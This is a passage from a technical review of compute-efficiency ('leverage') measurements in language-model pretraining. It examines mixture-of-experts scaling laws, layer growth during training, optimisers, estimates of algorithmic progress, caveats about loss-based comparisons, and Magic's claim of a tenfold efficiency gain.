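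The paper's text describes d as a positive constant, but its table of coefficients gives a negative value. The table must be right, because with Â below 1, leverage grows with compute only if the exponent in the law becomes more negative. A positive d would make the leverage at 10^20 FLOPs about 0.0004.

For an activation ratio of 3.1 percent and a granularity of 12, Â is 0.0473 and log₂ 12 is 3.585. The two granularity terms add up to −0.205. The remaining steps are

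- at 10^20 FLOPs, 1.23 − 1.522 − 0.205 = −0.497, so ρ = 0.0473^(−0.497) ≈ 4.6
- at 10^22 FLOPs, 1.23 − 1.674 − 0.205 = −0.649, so ρ = 0.0473^(−0.649) ≈ 7.2

Leverage in this design grows as C^0.10, as if the exponent of its loss curve were 10 percent larger than the dense model's. Granularity, by contrast, contributes a constant factor. Raising G from 2 to 12 multiplies the leverage of this design by 1.38 at any budget. Sparser designs gain more from scale:

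| Activation ratio (G = 12) | Leverage at 10^20 | Leverage at 10^22 | Growth per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 2.6 | 3.6 | 16% |
| 3.1% | 4.6 | 7.2 | 26% |
| 0.8% | 6.3 | 11.2 | 33% |

The figures at 10^22 FLOPs extrapolate the law to more than 30 times the largest budget in the comparison. Tian and colleagues fitted the law to leverages below 6 and tested it successfully on higher ones. This is some evidence that the formula has the right shape, but both sets of leverages come from loss curves with no floor, so any error in those curves would affect both.

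Part of the growth may also come from the dense baseline. Each dense model had the same compute per token as the mixtures it was compared with, so it trained on the same number of tokens at a given budget. According to the study's allocation laws, a dense model does better with a larger network and fewer tokens, and this difference widens with compute. Based on the Chinchilla exponents, this mismatch could inflate leverage by up to 15 percent at 10^18 FLOPs and 30 percent at 3 × 10^20. The leverage predicted by the law for the 3.1 percent design grows by almost 80 percent over the same range, so most of the growth would remain.

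How data is allocated can reverse the trend. Clark and colleagues (2022) trained all models on the same amount of text and concluded that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models shrinks as models get larger. Tian and colleagues attribute this result to undertraining of the mixture-of-experts models.

### Did the large run confirm a leverage of seven?

The law's main test compared only one pair of models, a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, both trained on the same trillion tokens. The comparison used training loss instead of loss on held-out text. The paper is also inconsistent about the result. Its introduction reports a lower final loss for the mixture-of-experts model, but a later section describes that model as nearly matching the dense one, with a difference of about 0.01 nats. That difference is equivalent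 to roughly 10 percent of compute, so it matters less than how the FLOPs are counted.

The claimed factor of seven is the ratio of active parameters. Attention and the output head take up a larger share of the smaller model's compute, so including them narrows the ratio. The published dimensions of the two models give the following estimates:

| What the count includes | Mixture-of-experts run (FLOPs) | Dense compute ÷ mixture-of-experts compute | Leverage predicted by the law |
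|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters only (6ND) | 5.1 × 10^21 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Plus attention, 4,096-token context | 7.1 × 10^21 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| Plus attention, 8,192-token context | 9.2 × 10^21 | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Plus attention and output head, 8,192-token context | 1.07 × 10^22 | 4.8 | 7.3 |

The prediction and the result agree well only in the first row, but according to the study, its FLOP count was a detailed one that included attention. With that count, the measured leverage is between 5 and 6, and the law's prediction was about 20 to 40 percent too high. The last row is closest to the 10^22 FLOPs for which the paper made its prediction, and it has the lowest ratio.

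Training both models on the same number of tokens is less of a problem. By the study's allocation laws, a trillion tokens exceeds the optimum for both models by similarly large factors, so most of the wasted compute cancels in the ratio. The pair is good evidence that a sparse model can have a large advantage at this scale, but weaker evidence that the advantage is larger than at 10^20 FLOPs, where the law already gives a ratio of about 4.6.

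### Models that gain layers during training

Chen and colleagues looked for architecture changes that improve the exponent. They reason that a network learns simple patterns early in training and more complex ones later, so a deep network wastes compute at the start on layers it can't yet use. Their networks have three groups of layers: a prelude, a core and a coda. In the best version, each token initially passes through two cores with separate weights. After roughly 70 percent of the training tokens, they pause training to copy the cores, and each token then passes through four. Early steps therefore use less compute than late ones.

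The researchers trained ladders from about 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. They measured leverage by interpolating between runs of a standard transformer, so these results need no extrapolation:

| Change from the standard transformer | Leverage at 10^18 | Leverage at 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| More layers for the same width | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Normalising between groups and adding back the prelude's output | 1.12 | 1.25 |
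| Both of these changes, with two cores throughout | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Both changes, growing from two cores to four | 1.30 | 1.55 |

The table shows both constant and growing gains. Extra depth alone shifts the curve by a constant 8 percent. The effect of growth during training increases with compute, as the last version's leverage over the one with two cores throughout rises from 1.09 to 1.16. Sharing one set of weights across all the cores saves memory but loses about 15 percent of compute efficiency at both ends of the range, so its effect is also nearly constant.

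The fitted exponents on FineWeb are 0.1168 for the growing model and 0.1113 for the standard transformer. By the formula above, leverage should rise by about 24 percent over this range when indexed by the baseline's compute. Measured leverage rises by 19 percent, from 1.30 to 1.55.

Results beyond 10^20 FLOPs depend on a second pair of ladders, which Chen and colleagues trained on FineWeb-Edu, a more educational selection of the same web text. They then trained a growing model with 7.4 billion final parameters on 1.23 × 10^21 FLOPs, eight times the largest budget in the fit. The frequently quoted figures have different kinds of support:

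| Leverage | Budget (FLOPs) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 10^20 | Interpolation between trained models, FineWeb |
| 1.6 | 10^20 | Fitted curves at the end of both ladders, FineWeb-Edu |
| 1.8 | 1.23 × 10^21 | Fitted curves; the researchers trained only the growing model at this budget |
| 2.7 | 10^25 | Fitted curves, with no run of either model near this budget |

The 7.4-billion-parameter run finished 0.03 nats below its predicted loss. That is encouraging for the method, but it doesn't confirm the leverage of 1.8. The increase from 1.6 to 1.8 corresponds to about 0.01 nats, a third of the prediction error. The standard transformer might also have finished below its predicted loss at this scale, for instance if the shared floor was too high. Training a standard transformer at the same budget would show whether the advantage grew.

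The projection of 2.7 is much less certain. Chen and colleagues report standard errors below 0.001 for the exponents. If both errors were close to 0.001, the 95 percent range at 10^25 FLOPs would be about 2.0 to 3.7, even if the leverage at 10^20 and the floor were exact. If the leverage grew at the slower rate measured on FineWeb, the projection would be 2.4.

The projection also assumes that networks keep getting deeper in proportion to their width. In networks widened at a fixed depth, the gain from normalising and adding back the prelude's output was constant. This supports the paper's explanation that the exponent improves because more of the added layers are useful. At 10^20 FLOPs, the prediction for a token settled after an estimated 20 layers in the deeper standard transformer, 24 in the version with two cores throughout and 36 in the growing one. The measure is only a rough guide,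 since later layers can still change the prediction.

The 7.4-billion-parameter model also matched GPT-3 13B, a 2020 OpenAI model, on a set of benchmarks while using about one-twentieth of the compute. This does not show that growth during training has a leverage of 20, because the two models used different data and the GPT-3 score is an estimate from a separate evaluation.

Leverage can also grow because the baseline runs out of data. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models for ten passes over the same 100 million tokens. Larger standard models began to memorise the text, and their loss stopped improving even with well-tuned weight decay. Looped transformers, which can pass tokens through one shared core repeatedly, matched the best loss of the tuned standard models with 1/2.2 of the compute when they used more passes through the core. With fresh text, the best number of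 passes through the core was only between one and two.

### Optimisers with longer memories

Ferbach and colleagues report a growing gain from an optimiser, ADANA. Most optimisers use momentum, a running average of past gradients. AdamW's average usually covers about ten steps, however long the run. ADANA lengthens it as training proceeds by setting the momentum coefficient at step t to

β(t) = 1 − δ/(δ + t),

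usually with δ = 8. The average then covers roughly the most recent eighth of the run. Long averages also accumulate noise, so ADANA adds the latest gradient separately and multiplies the average by (1 + t)^(1−κ). A larger κ gives the average less weight. ADANA also reduces weight decay over time, in proportion to 1/t.

On models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, ADANA with κ = 0.85 reached a leverage of up to 1.4 over AdamW, and its advantage grew with scale. Part of the gain comes from the shrinking weight decay, which alone improved AdamW by about 10 percent. At the largest sizes, ADANA's advantage over AdamW with the same weight-decay schedule was still more than 30 percent.

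The advantage grew with model size when κ was 0.85 or above and shrank when κ was 0.80 or below. At κ = 0.75, the advantage was under 20 percent at the largest sizes. The number of steps, which rose from about 14,000 in the smallest run to about 800,000 in the largest, probably explains much of this. By the end of the largest run, the multiplier on the average is about 8 with κ = 0.85 and 30 with κ = 0.75, so the second setting lets in far more noise. A value of κ chosen in a small-scale test could easily be a poor choice at larger scales.

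The growth may therefore depend on the number of steps in a run as much as on its compute. Ferbach and colleagues kept the batch at 65,536 tokens, so the number of steps rose in proportion to the number of tokens. Developers of large models normally use much bigger batches and fewer steps. With a batch eight times as large, ADANA did badly on the smallest models but improved as the models grew and eventually overtook Muon, and κ = 0.75 worked better than 0.85. ADANA's advantage does not seem to be limited to small batches, but the size of the advantage and the best value of κ both depend on the batch size.

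In the main experiments, Muon and AdEMAMix, another optimiser with long memory, also beat AdamW, but their advantage shrank with size. Chen and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the conflicting evidence on Muon. Its advantage over Adam stayed constant when they made networks only wider, but shrank when they increased depth together with width. "Scale" can mean a wider network, a deeper one, a longer run or a larger batch, and leverage that stays constant as one of these increases may change as another does.

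### What this does to estimates of algorithmic progress

Research on the history of AI uses the same ratio to estimate how much training methods have improved. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that language-model pretraining improved by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to trace this gain to particular inventions and found that most of it probably depends on scale.

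One set of experiments changed one component of small transformers at a time, including the normalisation, the optimiser and the encoding of token positions. Most changes gave a leverage below 2. Combining them with the switch from LSTMs to transformers gave a leverage of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. An LSTM is an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a compressed memory forward. The total leverage at this scale remains below 100 even after including published estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better tokenisers.

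The researchers then trained ladders of transformers and LSTMs with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. With a shared floor of 1.9 nats, the fitted exponents were 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, a far larger difference than in the studies above. This difference makes leverage grow as C^0.39, or 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. Within the experiments, the transformer's leverage was 7.9 at a loss 3.4 nats above the floor and 29 at 2.5 nats above it.

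Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Estimated leverage at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Other changes, including mixture-of-experts models | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

The first two changes make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate. At 10^16 FLOPs, the same changes would give a total factor of only about 20.

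The leverage of Chinchilla's rule over Kaplan's first falls and then rises with compute, so it is neither constant nor a power law. Gundlach and colleagues calculated it from the Chinchilla formula, assuming that developers had followed Kaplan's advice exactly. They got a leverage of 2.6 at 10^16 FLOPs, almost exactly 1 at 10^19, where the two rules recommend similar models, and 18 at 10^24. They used the original Chinchilla constants; with the constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, the 3.7 in the table falls to about 2.4. The total would stay the same, because Gundlach and colleagues split a single measured advantage over LSTMs between the first two rows.

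### How much weight the historical estimate can bear

The largest LSTM run used about 10^17 FLOPs. By extrapolation, an LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOPs to match the 2023 transformer, more than 100 million times the compute of that run. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they held the loss at 10^16 FLOPs fixed, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they held the coefficients fixed instead.

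Because the ratio changes this fast, the leverage also depends on which model's compute is specified. With the study's rounded constants, the same two curves give an early-style transformer a leverage of about 1,400 over the LSTM if the transformer is trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, and about 230 if the LSTM is trained with that amount.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because its training signal reached back only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could use 128. The researchers chose learning rates for both designs in short runs with 5 percent of the usual tokens, and they acknowledge that more thorough tuning could improve the LSTM's scaling. However, they also tested a two-layer LSTM, which did worse than the single-layer version and had a smaller exponent. Transformers seem likely to have a large advantage that grows with scale, but its size in 2023 is known only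 very roughly.

Papers also differ on what counts as a constant gain. Gundlach and colleagues treat improvements to the transformer since 2017 as independent of scale, because the exponent changed only from 0.089 to 0.093. That is a 4.5 percent increase, almost the same as the one Chen and colleagues present as a real improvement in scaling. From 10^17 to 10^22 FLOPs, this change in the exponent would increase leverage by a factor of about 1.7, which is small compared with the gain over LSTMs but larger than most architectural gains developers test today.

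The choice of reference model can greatly change the estimated rate of progress. Suppose developers train the same mixture-of-experts design every year, with budgets that grow about fourfold annually. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues find no improvement against a dense transformer, because they assume a constant leverage of 2 for mixture-of-experts models. The Ling law instead implies efficiency growth of about 15 percent a year against a dense transformer for the design with 3.1 percent of experts active.

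A figure such as 22,000 therefore applies only to a particular reference model and compute budget. Developers with small compute budgets have gained much less from the same inventions than developers with large ones. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about where the gains came from, slower growth in compute would also slow measured algorithmic progress. It would also make new methods of this kind harder to recognise, because their advantage may be small or absent at the scales developers can test.

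## What equal validation loss leaves out

Leverage treats two models with the same validation loss as equally good, and it counts only the FLOPs used to train them. Both simplifications are reasonable when two recipes differ in a single optimiser setting, but riskier when the recipes differ in tokeniser, training data or architecture, or when the models come from different companies.

### Bits per byte

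The loss per token rises when a tokeniser packs more text into each token, even if the model predicts the text equally well. Bits per byte corrects for this:

bits per byte = L / (T · ln 2),

where L is the loss in nats per token and T is the average number of bytes per token. Dividing by ln 2, or 0.693, converts nats to bits.

Limisiewicz and colleagues measured 4.57 bytes per token on English text for the Llama 3 tokeniser and 6.16 for SuperBPE, whose tokens can span several words. Suppose the baseline in the earlier worked example used the Llama 3 tokeniser and reached its loss of 2.519 nats per token at 10^20 FLOPs, while a method with the same compute used SuperBPE and reached 3.36. The method's loss per token is much higher, but its loss per byte is slightly lower, at 0.787 bits compared with 0.795 for the baseline. Converted to nats per Llama 3 token, the method's loss is 3.36 × 4.57/6.16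 = 2.493, which gives a leverage of 1.27.

T has to come from the validation text because an error of 1 percent in T changes the converted loss by 1 percent, which on this curve is equivalent to about 26 percent of compute. Context length needs similar care, because an equal number of tokens gives models with coarser tokenisers more text. Limisiewicz and colleagues therefore gave every model 8,192 bytes of context. They also found that the best number of bytes per token falls as compute grows, so a coarse tokeniser's leverage may shrink with scale.

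If both recipes use the same tokeniser, the conversion divides every loss and the fitted floor by the same constant, and leverage doesn't change.

### The choice of validation text

A model's losses on two different texts are closely related. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models on six datasets of web text, mathematics and code, and found that a shifted power law links the losses:

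L₁ = K·(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁.

L₀ is a model's loss on its own kind of training text, L₁ is its loss on another text, and E₀ and E₁ are their respective floors. When models are trained on web text with little code, further reductions in English loss bring smaller and smaller reductions in code loss, which levels off well above what training on code would reach. A baseline trained on such text might therefore never match the code loss of a method that adds code to the training data. The method's leverage on code would then be infinite, even if its leverage on English were below 1.

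Leverage is the same on both texts if the method and the baseline lie on the same loss-to-loss curve. Two models with equal L₀ then also have equal L₁, so the baseline needs the same compute to match the method on either text. Only changes that move a model onto a different curve can make leverage differ between the texts.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested this with more than 6,000 checkpoints. Changing the training data shifted the curves a lot, and changing the tokeniser shifted them moderately. Replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, had little effect, as did changing the model size, context length or learning rate. McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, in *Gemstones*, also found that transformers of different widths and depths ranked the same on four collections of web text. An architecture's leverage should therefore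 carry over to other validation texts much better than a data mixture's. The evidence for optimisers is thinner, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied AdamW's settings but did not test Muon or similar methods.

"Hardly moved" is also a judgement from charts, and shifts too small to see there can matter. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, looked for such shifts directly. They trained 255 models with 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs, 85 on each of three datasets, and fitted a power law to the ratio of the losses on two texts:

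G = γ·C^Δβ.

If Δβ is negative, the gap between the texts closes with scale. On MMLU, models trained on openly licensed text began with a loss 29 percent higher on humanities questions than on science and engineering questions, but the difference was within 5 percent at 10^20 FLOPs. Regional varieties of English behaved less uniformly. Relative to American English, Canadian English improved by 0.3 to 0.5 percent for each tenfold increase in compute, while Sri Lankan English fell behind by 0.5 to 0.9 percent. The ranking of some varieties also changed as compute increased.

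These shifts came from increasing model size; training a model of fixed size on more tokens left the gaps almost unchanged. Two recipes that reach the same web-text loss but split compute differently between model size and data may therefore differ slightly in loss on other English text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues saw no effect of model size, but a shift of 0.5 percent would be hard to spot on their charts. With a compute exponent of 0.05 and no loss floor, a shift of that size corresponds to about 10 percent of compute.

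By the same conversion, a new data mixture that lowers the loss by 1 percent on web text and raises it by 1 percent on code has a leverage of 1.22 on web text and 0.82 on code. A single leverage figure for the mixture depends on how much of each the validation set contains.

### Benchmark scores

Developers want a low loss because models with lower loss usually perform better on tasks. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plotted benchmark results against validation bits per byte for models of several sizes, trained using different methods of stretching limited data. All the runs fell on a single curve. For large differences in loss, this is good evidence that equal loss means roughly equal ability.

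Small differences in loss are harder to confirm with benchmarks. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared a 150-million-parameter baseline with seven variants. All seven had higher average accuracy than the baseline's 41.0 percent, but the one with the lowest loss came second in accuracy. A difference of 0.05 nats in loss corresponded to only 1 or 2 percentage points of accuracy. At that rate, a leverage of 1.1, or about 0.01 nats on the worked example's curve, would raise accuracy by 0.2 to 0.4 points. The sampling error of a test with 10,000 questions is about 0.5 points, so a test of that size can't confirm such a small leverage.

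Scoring the probability of the correct answer, in bits per byte, reduces the noise. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that this measure gave smoother trends than accuracy and usually led to the same choice of batch size as validation loss. Question format also matters. When Held and colleagues scored only the letter of an MMLU answer, scale explained 28 percent of the variance in loss. Scoring the letter together with the answer's text raised this to 61 percent and left the best accuracy almost unchanged.

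Some training choices make loss an unreliable guide to ability. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models with identical loss had different accuracy, apparently because the optimiser had settled in flatter regions of the loss surface for some of them. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports that autoregressive models overfitting on repeated data kept improving on benchmarks while their validation loss rose. This can happen because a multiple-choice score depends only on which answer has the lowest loss. If the right answer's loss rises from 2.0 to 2.3 nats while the best wrong answer's rises from 2.2 to 2.9, the model predicts the text less well but favours the right answer by 0.6 nats instead of 0.2.

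The ranking of methods can also change after pretraining. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different weight decay values and then fine-tuned them on reasoning tasks. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, a weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning. In four of the five groups of models, the weight decay that worked best after fine-tuning was higher than the one that gave the lowest pretraining loss. If the 1-billion-parameter models were compared only by pretraining loss, 0.3 would be rated less compute-efficient than 0.1.

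One alternative is to leave out the loss and fit accuracy to compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with up to 17 billion parameters and found that

−ln Q = A·C^(−α)

describes the accuracy Q well, once they had rescaled multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as zero. They fitted the law to budgets of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. In one comparison, the average relative error was 2.0 percent, against 6 to 7 percent for methods that predict the loss first and convert it to accuracy. The 2 percent is a favourable figure, though. Across all twelve benchmarks the average was 4.7 percent, and it reached 13 percent on one coding test.

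This law can be inverted like a loss curve, so a leverage for accuracy is possible:

C_base = (A / (−ln Q*))^(1/α),

where Q* is the method's accuracy. With an exponent of 0.2, for example, a rise from 70 to 72 percent is worth 1.5 times the compute. On a test of 1,000 questions, the sampling error is already 1.4 points. Accuracy is therefore better suited to checking a leverage of 3 than to measuring one of 1.2. Krajewski and colleagues also used a single training recipe without mixtures of experts or alternative optimisers, so their results don't establish that two recipes with equal loss have equal accuracy.

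### Seconds instead of FLOPs

Hardware rarely performs arithmetic at its full speed, and some recipes use it better than others. If the method runs at s* FLOPs per second and the baseline at s_base on the same machines, the leverage in time is

ρ_time = ρ · s* / s_base.

A leverage of 1.4 shrinks to 1.12 if the method runs 20 percent slower, and disappears if it runs 29 percent slower.

Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, measured how much this matters for optimisers. They trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted one Chinchilla formula for all optimisers, with two adjustments for each:

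L = E + A/(ρ_N·N)^α + B/(ρ_D·D)^β.

An optimiser with ρ_D = 2 learns as much from each token as AdamW does from two, and ρ_N does the same for parameters. If both optimisers use their best split between size and data, the leverage is simply ρ_N·ρ_D, because the formula treats the run as an AdamW run with that many times the compute. For Muon this gives 0.96 × 2.08 = 2.0. The researchers then replaced the number of tokens with the training time on eight H100 GPUs and fitted the formula again:

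| Optimiser | Data factor | Time factor | Model-size factor in the time fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Muon | 2.08 | 1.01 | 1.22 |
| Scion | 1.99 | 1.26 | 1.04 |
| Shampoo | 1.55 | 1.11 | 0.97 |
| SOAP | 2.57 | 1.44 | 0.92 |

Every optimiser's advantage is much smaller when measured in seconds. Part of Muon's reappears in the last column, where a Muon model performs like an AdamW model 22 percent larger. Muon's extra arithmetic can't explain the drop, because it adds only 1 percent for a matrix 1,024 wide with Volkova and colleagues' batches of about 524,000 tokens. They warn that the time factors depend heavily on the implementation and hardware, so a better implementation of Muon could score much higher. The data factors also vary. On a second architecture and dataset, Muon's was 1.41 and SOAP's 1.75.

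Network shape has a similar effect. McLeish and colleagues found that deep, narrow models reached a lower loss for the same FLOPs, but wide, shallow ones did better for the same GPU hours. A GPU can work on all parts of a wide layer at once, but it must finish one layer before starting the next. Width may have less of an advantage in the many large training runs that split the layers into stages on different GPUs, which McLeish and colleagues did not do. A modest leverage from extra depth, such as the 1.08 that Chen and colleagues measured, could easily disappear in practice.

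### Memory and serving

A mixture-of-experts model's training FLOPs cover only the experts that each token uses, but all the experts must stay in memory because the next token may use any of them. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. Training with AdamW typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and running averages. That is about 26 terabytes for this model, which would fill 320 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each before storing any intermediate results. A dense model with 49 billion parameters would need ten of these GPUs. The FLOP count also omits the time spent moving tokens between GPUs to reach their experts.

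The same problem arises when the developer serves the model to users. To generate a token, the hardware must read the weights of every expert in use. In a layer that uses 8 of 256 experts per token, as Beam does, a single request uses 3 percent of them. If the router spreads tokens evenly, a batch of 32 requests uses 64 percent and a batch of 128 uses 98 percent. In large batches, each read serves more tokens, so sparse models are cheapest to serve with heavy traffic and many GPUs. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that spreading the experts over many GPUs can considerably improve performance per dollar. A user with a single small server gets little of this benefit.

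Serving can also outweigh training in plain arithmetic. Generating or reading a token takes about 2N FLOPs, so a model that processes S tokens over its lifetime uses roughly

6ND + 2NS.

For example, a baseline with 10 billion parameters takes 1.2 × 10^22 FLOPs to train on 200 billion tokens and another 2 × 10^22 to process a trillion tokens when served. A method with a leverage of 1.5 reaches the same loss with 0.8 × 10^22 training FLOPs. But if its model needs 30 percent more compute per token, serving takes 2.6 × 10^22, and the total rises from 3.2 × 10^22 to 3.4 × 10^22.

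Leverage can also understate a gain. If a better optimiser trains the same architecture at the same number of tokens per parameter, a leverage of 1.5 means the baseline would need a model about 22 percent larger to reach the same loss. The method's model is therefore cheaper to serve for as long as it is in use.

### When data runs out

All of this assumes that a developer can turn more compute into a lower loss by training on more text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al.) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year and web text by only 3 percent. It studies the extreme case of a fixed 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. With the standard recipe, repeating the text too often or making the model too large raised the loss, and the lowest loss was about 3.75 nats. A method that reaches 3.5 nats on the same text has infinite compute leverage over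 this baseline, however much compute it uses.

Kim and colleagues therefore compare the loss each recipe approaches as its compute grows without limit. With weight decay up to 30 times the usual value, larger models kept improving, and the losses followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

with N in billions of parameters. The asymptote, 3.43, is the recipe's score. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models of 300 million parameters gave a lower asymptote of 3.34. Increasing both the number of models and their size gave 3.17.

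These figures convert into a ratio of data in the same way that losses convert into leverage. The researchers fitted the standard recipe's best loss to the number of distinct tokens and calculated how many it would need to match each asymptote. It would need 2.29 times as many as the single-model recipe and 5.17 times as many as the combined one. These token counts require no extrapolation, because even the larger is about 1 billion (5.17 × 200 million) and the researchers had trained the standard recipe on up to 1.6 billion. The asymptotes are extrapolated, because nobody can train infinitely many infinitely large models. The best ensemble the researchers trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, had a ratio of 3.75.

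The ratio is also less sensitive to noise than compute leverage. The asymptotes varied by up to 0.02 nats between seeds, which changes the ratio of 5.17 by about 7 percent. On the worked example's compute curve, whose exponent is much smaller than the data curve's 0.24, the same error would change compute leverage by about 20 percent.

Serving an ensemble of five models takes five times the arithmetic of serving one, but a smaller model can keep much of the ensemble's gain. Kim and colleagues trained one 300-million-parameter model on text generated by an ensemble of eight and kept 83 percent of the improvement. The gains extended to three benchmarks of simple science and common-sense questions. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) notes that the researchers ran these benchmarks only after choosing their recipes by validation loss, so they can't have tuned the recipes to the benchmarks.

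### Magic's claim of a tenfold gain

Comparisons between companies combine most of these problems. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a post by a company that develops coding models, claims that its recipe is more than ten times as compute-efficient as those of leading open models. Magic trained four models with about 10^21 to 10^24 FLOPs, fitted a curve to their losses, and found where it reached each open model's loss. Dividing the open model's FLOPs by that budget gave the following multipliers:

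| Open model | FLOPs (6ND) | Tokens per active parameter | Private code | Research papers | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 680 | 48 | 45 | 127 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2,400 | 29 | 24 | 72 |
| Kimi K2 | 2.9 × 10^24 | 490 | 31 | 41 | 58 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6.6 × 10^24 | 360 | 47 | 35 | 15 |

The curve fit is the smallest concern here, because the comparison needs no extrapolation. On private code, Magic's run with 1.6 × 10^23 FLOPs reached 0.202 bits per byte, and the open models reached 0.202 to 0.206. Rounding matters, since 0.001 bits per byte near that point corresponds to between 14 and 34 percent of compute, but it can't remove a factor of 30.

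Magic correctly accounted for differences between tokenisers by using bits per byte, and asked an outside company, Fireworks, to verify the open models' losses. Its choice of held-out text is harder to assess. The code came from Magic's own codebase and from other startups, the papers were recent and had few citations, and another company's model, Kimi K3, wrote the mathematical solutions. Magic removed test documents that overlapped with its own training data. It could not check for overlap with the open models' training data, but any such overlap would have helped those models.

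However, the multipliers depend heavily on the validation text. Magic reports a multiplier of 120 over DeepSeek V4 Pro on computer science papers and 21 on mathematics papers. Magic attributes its progress partly to data curation and says it gave some subjects lower priority. Training data changes how losses on different texts relate, so these multipliers may not hold for text in general.

Magic publishes the parameter and token counts behind the open models' 6ND FLOP figures but only the product for its own, so readers can't check whether 6ND suits its architecture and training objective. Magic's FLOP count also leaves out attention, as 6ND always does, and any compute other models used to generate training text.

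The open models' developers also trained them far past the compute-optimal point, on hundreds or thousands of tokens per active parameter. The refitted Chinchilla formula implies that a dense model trained on 680 tokens per parameter needs about 2.8 times as much compute as one trained on 20 to reach the same loss. At 2,400 tokens per parameter, the factor is about 6. These factors are only rough guides for sparse models, which have a different optimum. If Magic trained closer to the optimum, part of its multiplier comes from accepting a model that is more expensive to serve. If it overtrained just as much, the difference in overtraining doesn't contribute to the multiplier.

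"Leading" also has a limited meaning, because the base models behind Claude, Gemini and GPT are not public. Magic puts Kimi K3 at 2.5 times the efficiency of Kimi K2, and Meta's Muse Spark at 3.3 times. If those factors apply to private code, the multiplier of 31 over Kimi K2 falls to about 12 over Kimi K3 and 9 over Muse Spark.

A test of mathematical ability is only a loose check on the loss comparison. After a short period of reinforcement learning, Magic's 10^23-FLOP model solved 31 percent of 400 private competition problems and its 10^24-FLOP model solved 72 percent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 65 percent. The smaller Magic model's loss was roughly equal to DeepSeek's on code and papers, and lower on mathematical reasoning. But DeepSeek's model probably had far more reinforcement learning, so the gap in scores is weak evidence about pretraining.

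Magic's results are good evidence that its whole recipe, including the data, reaches a low loss on these texts with much less counted compute than the open models used. They don't show how much of the difference comes from better algorithms, better-matched data, or a different number of tokens per parameter. Magic could help clarify this by publishing its model's size and token count, and by training a known open recipe on Magic's data at one of its smaller compute budgets.
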